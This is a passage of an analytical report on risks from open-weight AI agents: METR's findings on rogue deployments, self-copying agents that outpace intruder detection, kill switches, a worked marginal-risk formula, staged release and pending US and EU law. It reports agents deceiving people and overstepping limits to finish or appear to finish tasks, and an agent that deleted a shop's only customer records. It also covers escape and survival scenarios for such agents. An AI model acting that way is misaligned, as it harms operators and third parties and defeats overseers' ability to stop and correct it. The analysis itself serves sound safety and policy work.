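METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their best internal models and private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that agents there could set up a very small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone's approval or knowledge, and might have a reason to do so. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

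METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent trying only to pass a test has little reason to keep running afterwards, so this suggests that such failures are more likely to stay contained.

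The result only partly carries over to open-weight agents. They should also be weak at stealth and strategy, since open models are generally less capable than the ones METR studied. But the finding that rogue deployments would not last assumes that a company with full control of its machines is trying hard to stop them. A small operator with a failing agent may not investigate, and once copies are on other people's machines, no single organisation can shut them all down. On the other hand, an escaped open-weight agent has to find its own computing power, while an agent inside such a company starts with access to an enormous amount.

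### Why such agents might stay small

Sceptics can accept all of this evidence and still expect rogue agents to remain only a nuisance. An agent on an open model would compete for work and chips with companies that have better models and far more money. It would earn little, even if its abilities would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, because its earnings depend on how it compares with everyone else's AI. The strongest open models need hardware that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the models that fit on one chip are less able to earn money or avoid detection.

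Companies are also experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. These tools work best on servers that a company controls, but cloud companies that rent out chips could use similar tools on customers they suspect.

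Theft weakens the argument from cost, because an agent on stolen machines doesn't have to be competitive. An agent can also copy itself faster than organisations typically detect intruders. Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas they cite a median detection time of ten days. Governments might also struggle to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, and working out who or what was responsible was a key need.

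The sceptics probably have the better case about today's open models, mainly because machines with suitable chips are scarce and nobody has shown an agent finding them and keeping access. Their case is weaker against a small population of agents surviving for years. Such a population would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, since UK AISI's examples of harm range from a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. But it could switch to each stronger open model as developers released it, and so become more dangerous without another escape.

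### A test that could settle it

The most informative number would be how many working successors an agent produces before somebody shuts it down. Researchers could measure this in a small, sealed replica of the internet with ordinary defences, paid work, few machines with suitable chips, and a team trying to remove the agents. They would test the strongest open-weight models, including versions with refusals removed, first alone and then in increasingly large groups, as Crawley and Tanaka recommend. Because the weights are public, an institute could do this without the developer's permission.

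An average well below one in every group size, say 0.1, would mean that escapes of that generation of models should die out under those conditions. An average above one under realistic defences would be a strong reason to hold back any unreleased model. The results would go out of date as models and software improved, so researchers would have to repeat the test for each generation.

Security researchers could put deliberately weak servers with suitable chips on the real internet as decoys, and record whether any agent installs a model on them and uses it to look for more machines. If no agent did this on hundreds of such servers in a year, that would be decent evidence that no large population was spreading by attacking machines like these, though the decoys would miss agents that rent servers.

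## How marginal-risk analysis changes when the agent causes the harm

Kapoor and colleagues designed their six steps to assess the risk from people who want to do harm, whereas the engineer at the online shop only wanted a repair. An analyst who studies agent failures can keep the six steps but has to change the questions in most of them. The answers then fit into a simple formula for the harm a release adds each year.

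### The six steps for agent failures

Threat identification usually starts with possible attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) organises pre-release checks around attacker profiles. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a model into four groups, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to teams with as much money and expertise as a developer. In an agent failure nobody has a motive, and how much the model would help a novice build a weapon doesn't matter. The analyst therefore describes the agent's tools and permissions, the tasks operators give it, how many runs they start and how often a run goes wrong. Intent matters only for the few operators who deliberately let an agent loose.

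*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, attributes past incidents to agents that had permission to do things nobody could undo, such as sending emails, running code and changing databases. An analyst can grade permissions by how hard the actions they allow are to undo. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, rates reading a file at 0, editing a file that has a saved history at 0.10, deleting something that can be restored at 0.70 and sending an email at 0.80. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a company should adjust them to its own backups and approval steps. The online shop's agent deleted the only copy of the customer records, so that action would rate above 0.70.

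The next step is to estimate existing risk, which here means the harm that the same work already causes. Without the open model, an operator might have rented a closed agent, used an older open model, asked an employee to do the job, or left it undone. Each alternative gives a different baseline. Employees also delete backups by mistake, so a fair comparison has to include their errors.

Existing defences also change, because the operator now controls most of them. The shop has no reason to remove a safeguard that protects its own records, so resistance to deliberate removal, a central problem in research on misuse, matters much less. Developers can publish a guard model, which checks another model's inputs and outputs, alongside the weights. Anyone can disable it, but Tse and colleagues think such add-ons still help to prevent accidents. Preventing accidents is most of what they need to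 do for agent failures, provided that they are on by default and don't annoy a hurried engineer into switching them off.

The most useful tests of marginal risk cover the model both as released and after ordinary changes. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, but few businesses will do that. Many will fine-tune a model on their own documents, which can accidentally weaken its safety training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for model cards, the documents that accompany models. Developers would state whether they repeated their safety tests after further training and compared the results with the base model. For agents, the checklist should also cover behavior, such as whether a fine-tuned model still stops when it lacks permission to delete a file.

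Ease of defence concerns what people can do once the weights are public. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosting companies know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. A licence can also help a little. According to 凤凰网, the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review only from companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, which leaves out most hosts and everyone who runs the weights privately.

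Agent failures may be easier to trace back to a model than misuse is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for embedding identifying patterns in weights and for working out which base model a variant comes from. Making these patterns survive later changes is an unsolved problem. But the shop, unlike a criminal, has no reason to erase them, so they only have to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

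The last step, uncertainty and assumptions, matters more for harm the agent causes than for misuse, because the analyst has to estimate several quantities that nobody has measured well.

### A formula for the added harm

The harm a release adds in a year is the harm from the open runs minus the harm from the closed runs they replace:

Added harm = (N_open × p_open × u_open × S_open) − (N_replaced × p_closed × u_closed × S_closed)

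N is the number of runs per year, p is the failure rate, u is the share of failures that nobody stops in time, and S is the average severity of an unstopped failure. N_replaced includes only the closed-model runs that would have happened without the release. If the open model replaces employees or an older open model, the analyst subtracts the same product, calculated for whatever it replaces.

Suppose, for illustration, that operators start 2 million open runs a year, of which 1.5 million replace closed runs and 500,000 are new. The open and closed models both fail once in 100,000 runs, and their unstopped failures are equally severe on average. Somebody stops 90% of the closed agents' failures but only 50% of the open agents' failures.

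| | Runs a year | Failures | Share not stopped | Unstopped failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open runs | 2 million | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Closed runs they replace | 1.5 million | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Added by the release | 0.5 million | 5 | | 8.5 |

The release adds 8.5 unstopped failures a year. If open failures were stopped as reliably as closed ones, the open runs would produce only 2 unstopped failures, and the release would add 0.5. That 0.5 comes from extra use, and the other 8 come from weaker stopping. (Two of those 8 occur in the new runs, so extra use and weaker stopping partly overlap.)

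The open model in this example is no more likely to misbehave than the closed one, yet it causes nearly seven times as many unstopped failures as the runs it replaces. Comparing only the two models' test behavior would show no difference. Either halving the open model's failure rate or stopping 75% of its failures instead of 50% would cut the added failures from 8.5 to 3.5. To add no failures, the open model would have to fail only about once in 670,000 runs.

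Marginal risk can also be negative. Suppose the 1.5 million runs replaced jobs that people did by hand, that they made a mistake in one job in 10,000, and that somebody caught 90% of the mistakes in time. People would have caused 15 unstopped failures a year, so the release would reduce the total by five. An analyst who compares open agents only with closed ones will miss this benefit.

Contained and self-sustaining failures need separate values of S. The earlier invented costs were $50,000 for a contained failure and $100 billion for a self-sustaining one. If one in 10,000 unstopped failures sustains itself, the 8.5 added failures would cause $425,000 a year in contained damage and $85 million a year in expected catastrophic damage.

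The formula covers one year, but people keep using downloaded weights while the baseline changes. Suppose that in the second year open use halves to 1 million runs, 750,000 of them replacing closed runs, and the closed provider has cut its failure rate to one in a million. The open runs then cause 5 unstopped failures, while the closed runs they replaced would have caused fewer than 0.1. The release adds about 4.9 failures, more than half of the first year's 8.5, because only the closed model improved.

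### How small additions grow into a large total

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, and the formula can quantify this. Suppose a second developer publishes a slightly better open model that fails at the same rate and whose failures are stopped equally rarely. It takes over all 2 million runs of the earlier model and attracts 200,000 more, half of them from closed agents and half new. Compared with a world that already has the earlier model, the new release adds only 0.9 unstopped failures a year.

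If nine more developers each publish a similar improvement, each of the ten successors adds 0.9 unstopped failures a year. With the original 8.5, open models then add 17.5 a year compared with a world without them. Every successor's developer can also point out that not publishing would have left operators with the previous model.

An analyst should calculate the added harm twice, once against the world as it is and once against a fixed starting point, such as the year before the first strong open agent. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar, asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. But a single developer can't control the total harm from many developers' models. A regulator, or an agreement among developers, would have to set a limit for all open models together, and no such limit exists.

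The same arithmetic sometimes favours publishing. If a new model took over those 2 million runs from an older open model and failed half as often, it would prevent 5 unstopped failures a year. Nobody can recall the older weights, so releasing a better model may be the most practical way to get people to stop using them. A strict rule against new releases would rule out that option.

### Evaluating the model that people will run

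Developers of open models rarely do evaluations suited to open release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, which mostly suit closed models, leave out risks specific to open ones. They propose four evaluation approaches and check 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

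For agent failures, a proposed evaluation is useful only if it improves the estimate of at least one term in the formula. Testing the released model with sensible permissions gives one value of p. Operators will use many variants and set-ups, so p_open should be the average of p across them, weighted by number of runs. An evaluation that covers the ten most popular fine-tuned variants and a few careless set-ups would improve the estimate of that average more than another thousand runs of the original model.

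Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever they make a material change to the training data, the model's tool use or the way they release it. This is sensible for the developer, but most changes to an open model are made by other people after release. Casper and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is harder because open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions. In the formula's terms, the developer may know p for the original weights, hosts know part of N, and only operators know how often they catch a failure.

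Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, which cover training data, training algorithms, evaluation, deployment and monitoring of the wider ecosystem. Better training could lower the failure rate, safer deployment could raise the share of failures that somebody stops, and ecosystem monitoring would help to count the runs. But a solution's value against agent failures can differ sharply from its value against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data protects against malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. An agent needs no dangerous knowledge to delete a folder, though, so this filtering would hardly change the shop's risk.

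### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it gradually. GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example for a strong open-weight model. Z.AI announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tried it in controlled settings first. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August and acknowledged that it could not control how people used them.

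Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by Abdullahi, said that as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations have to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

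Z.AI's delay was about deliberate hacking, and security experts were the right people to test for that. To learn about agent failures, a developer would also need more time and tests by ordinary customers, including small businesses that don't read the instructions. At the example's rate of 2 million runs a year, two weeks of full use would produce about 77,000 runs. If the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, the developer would have only a 54% chance of seeing even one failure in that time. Raising that chance to 95% would take about eight weeks.

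During those weeks the developer can still withdraw the model, correct it or reset customers' permissions, which is the main benefit of staging. But the trial runs on the developer's own systems, so it gives little information about u_open, the share of failures that nobody stops on private machines. In the example, u_open matters most. A developer could add an intermediate stage in which a few outside hosts and volunteer businesses run the weights themselves and report what they notice. However, one of them could leak the weights, which would end the staging early.

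*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers should open a model only in proportion to the safety they have demonstrated, which is attractive for a decision that nobody can reverse. But showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, in conditions like those of real use. No company could run enough tests to show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion runs, so the rule would either block every release or accept weaker evidence for catastrophes than for ordinary failures.

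### Lower thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because people deploy open weights in more varied and less controlled settings, and because more people can modify the model for harm. The second reason mostly doesn't apply to agent failures, but the first does, and the formula quantifies it. If 50% of an open model's failures and 10% of a closed model's go unstopped, the open model has to fail one-fifth as often to cause the same number of unstopped failures per run.

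This threshold is for how often a model fails, whereas Tse and colleagues' thresholds are for what it can do. A stronger agent may fail less often but do more damage when it does, so the two kinds of threshold can give opposite results. Capability is a reasonable proxy for severity, especially for failures that could sustain themselves, but a poor one for frequency.

The difference matters for small models. Tse and colleagues suggest light-touch measures for models well below the frontier, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. Suppose a small model that runs on a single workstation is used for 10 million runs a year and fails once in every 100,000, and half of those failures are not stopped. It would cause 50 unstopped failures a year, five times as many as the larger open model in the example. Most would probably be minor, but a release process that checks only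 the strongest models would miss them all.

### Working out who can stop a failure

Since so much depends on whether somebody stops the agent, analysts need a way to study how that could fail without good statistics. Carlucci and colleagues borrow methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a set of control loops. The analyst lists who controls each process, what actions they can take and what feedback they get, then asks how each action could be missing, wrong or late. With a companion method, the analyst looks for gaps in published safety plans, and with a third, studies how ordinary variations in daily work can slowly weaken a safeguard.

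Carlucci and colleagues apply these to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they reconstruct from public documents. They find that the documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but responsibility in much less. For example, the documents give somebody the authority to expand the agents' use but name nobody who can pause or restrict them. The companies may have such people and not mention them. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for agents that act quickly.

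The study covers only the company itself, but its questions also work for an open model if the analyst follows the weights from the developer to the host and the shop. At the shop, the engineer controls the agent mainly by setting its permissions, and she learns what it did from the log. If the agent finishes in ten minutes and she reads the log the next morning, she learns of a deletion too late to stop it. If the shop runs the weights itself, the developer and the host have no part in this oversight. The engineer can easily fix the problem by removing the agent's permission to delete beforehand or by making it wait for approval before it deletes anything.

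This kind of analysis identifies failures that nobody can stop, though it doesn't produce a probability. For those failures, the analyst should set u close to 100%, whatever the average is. Analysts will draw the loops differently, as Carlucci and colleagues admit, but others can at least check their drawings.

### Open weights and unintended actions in the law

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators to keep such demands proportionate to their purpose, as *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer whose model poses systemic risk. Tse and colleagues write that, under the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, such developers have to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, track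 and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. But *Beyond the Binary* warns of a two-tier system if regulators scrutinise closed models and let similar open ones through with little oversight.

Several of these duties are harder to carry out for agent failures in open models. A developer can only report the incidents it hears about, and it may never hear about the shop's. Under the Code, a company that modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A shop that fine-tunes a model on customer emails would probably stay below that line even if its agent became ten times more likely to delete things. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead suggests using the EU's product liability rules against companies that deploy modified models, which would give people outside the shop a way to recover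 their losses.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that cover loss of control. The EU Code also addresses it, but Carlucci and colleagues find that neither defines the term fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

At the federal level, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the Trump administration should extend its voluntary safety review to open-weight models. Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026, but they differ in how they would handle unintended harm:

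- Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies, together with a power for the government to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws.
- Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers for outsiders who want to take an AI developer to court, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
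- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
- Anthropic's own draft would let the government block a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

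Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, and thinks it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The draft's wording is also difficult to apply to open weights, because a published model is outside its developer's control from the first download. Lawmakers would have to define what counts as escaping. The thresholds also depend only on severity, so a law like this would ignore the 8.5 contained failures in the example, which would cost $425,000 a year, however many similar releases followed.

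A power to block a model is most useful before the developer releases the weights. Liability can still work after release, because it gives the developer a reason to ship safe defaults and the shop a reason to keep them. But if the shop fine-tuned the model and gave it the administrator's password, a court would have to decide how much of the damage is the developer's fault. Small developers who can't afford that legal uncertainty might stop publishing weights, and a foreign developer might be hard to sue.

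### The objection that the numbers are guesses

A supporter of open models could object that this analysis makes invented numbers look scientific. No one has measured how often open agents fail, how many of those failures operators catch, or how many closed-model runs a release replaces. An official who wanted to block a useful model could choose a high failure rate. Even Carlucci and colleagues think that multiplying probabilities doesn't work for loss of control.

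Cautious assessors sometimes block useful things because they can't predict them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says conventional risk management requires a company to list everything a system will do before approving it. Companies can't do this for general-purpose agents, so many never get beyond the experimental stage, or their owners restrict them to narrow tasks. Restricting open weights on the same grounds would take a tool away from everyone because of what a few might do with it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that a ban would remove only part of the danger, since customers can also fine-tune away the safeguards of some closed models.

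A developer who publishes a model without an estimate is also guessing, and outsiders can't examine or challenge a guess that isn't written down. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which calculates risk scores for agents by multiplying uncertain parameters, advises using the scores for comparison and not as estimates of actual losses. Some comparisons are reliable even when the inputs are poor. In the example, as long as the two models fail equally often, 94% of the added harm comes from weaker stopping, whether they fail once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. The developer would know to work on monitoring and safe defaults first.

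The analyst can also use ranges instead of single guesses. *agent-risk* (2026) gives a framework for assessing changes to agents. It keeps unresolved cases as intervals and requires people to declare the loss they are measuring and their decision rule before they see the results. This would stop a company from picking a definition of loss that favours approval, or an official from picking one that favours refusal.

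Suppose the failure rate is between one in a million and one in 10,000 for both models, and 30% to 70% of the open model's failures go unstopped. With the other numbers unchanged, the release adds between 0.45 and 125 unstopped failures a year. If the developer had declared a limit of 50, it couldn't tell whether the release would exceed that limit, and the sensible choice would be a staged release to collect more data. If the data narrowed the estimated failure rate to between one in 200,000 and one in 50,000, the release would add between about 2 and 25 unstopped failures a year, and the developer could publish the weights. If the limit were 1 instead, the developer would have to hold the weights back or find a way to stop more failures.

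Staged release can narrow the estimate for ordinary failures within a few months, but not for catastrophes. If each of the 500,000 new runs is worth $5 to the operator, together they are worth $2.5 million a year, far more than the $425,000 of contained damage. Once the $100 billion catastrophe is included, publishing is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 400,000 unstopped failures leads to one. Staged release could not measure a share that small, so the decision would still depend on judgement about how likely an escaped agent is to keep itself going.
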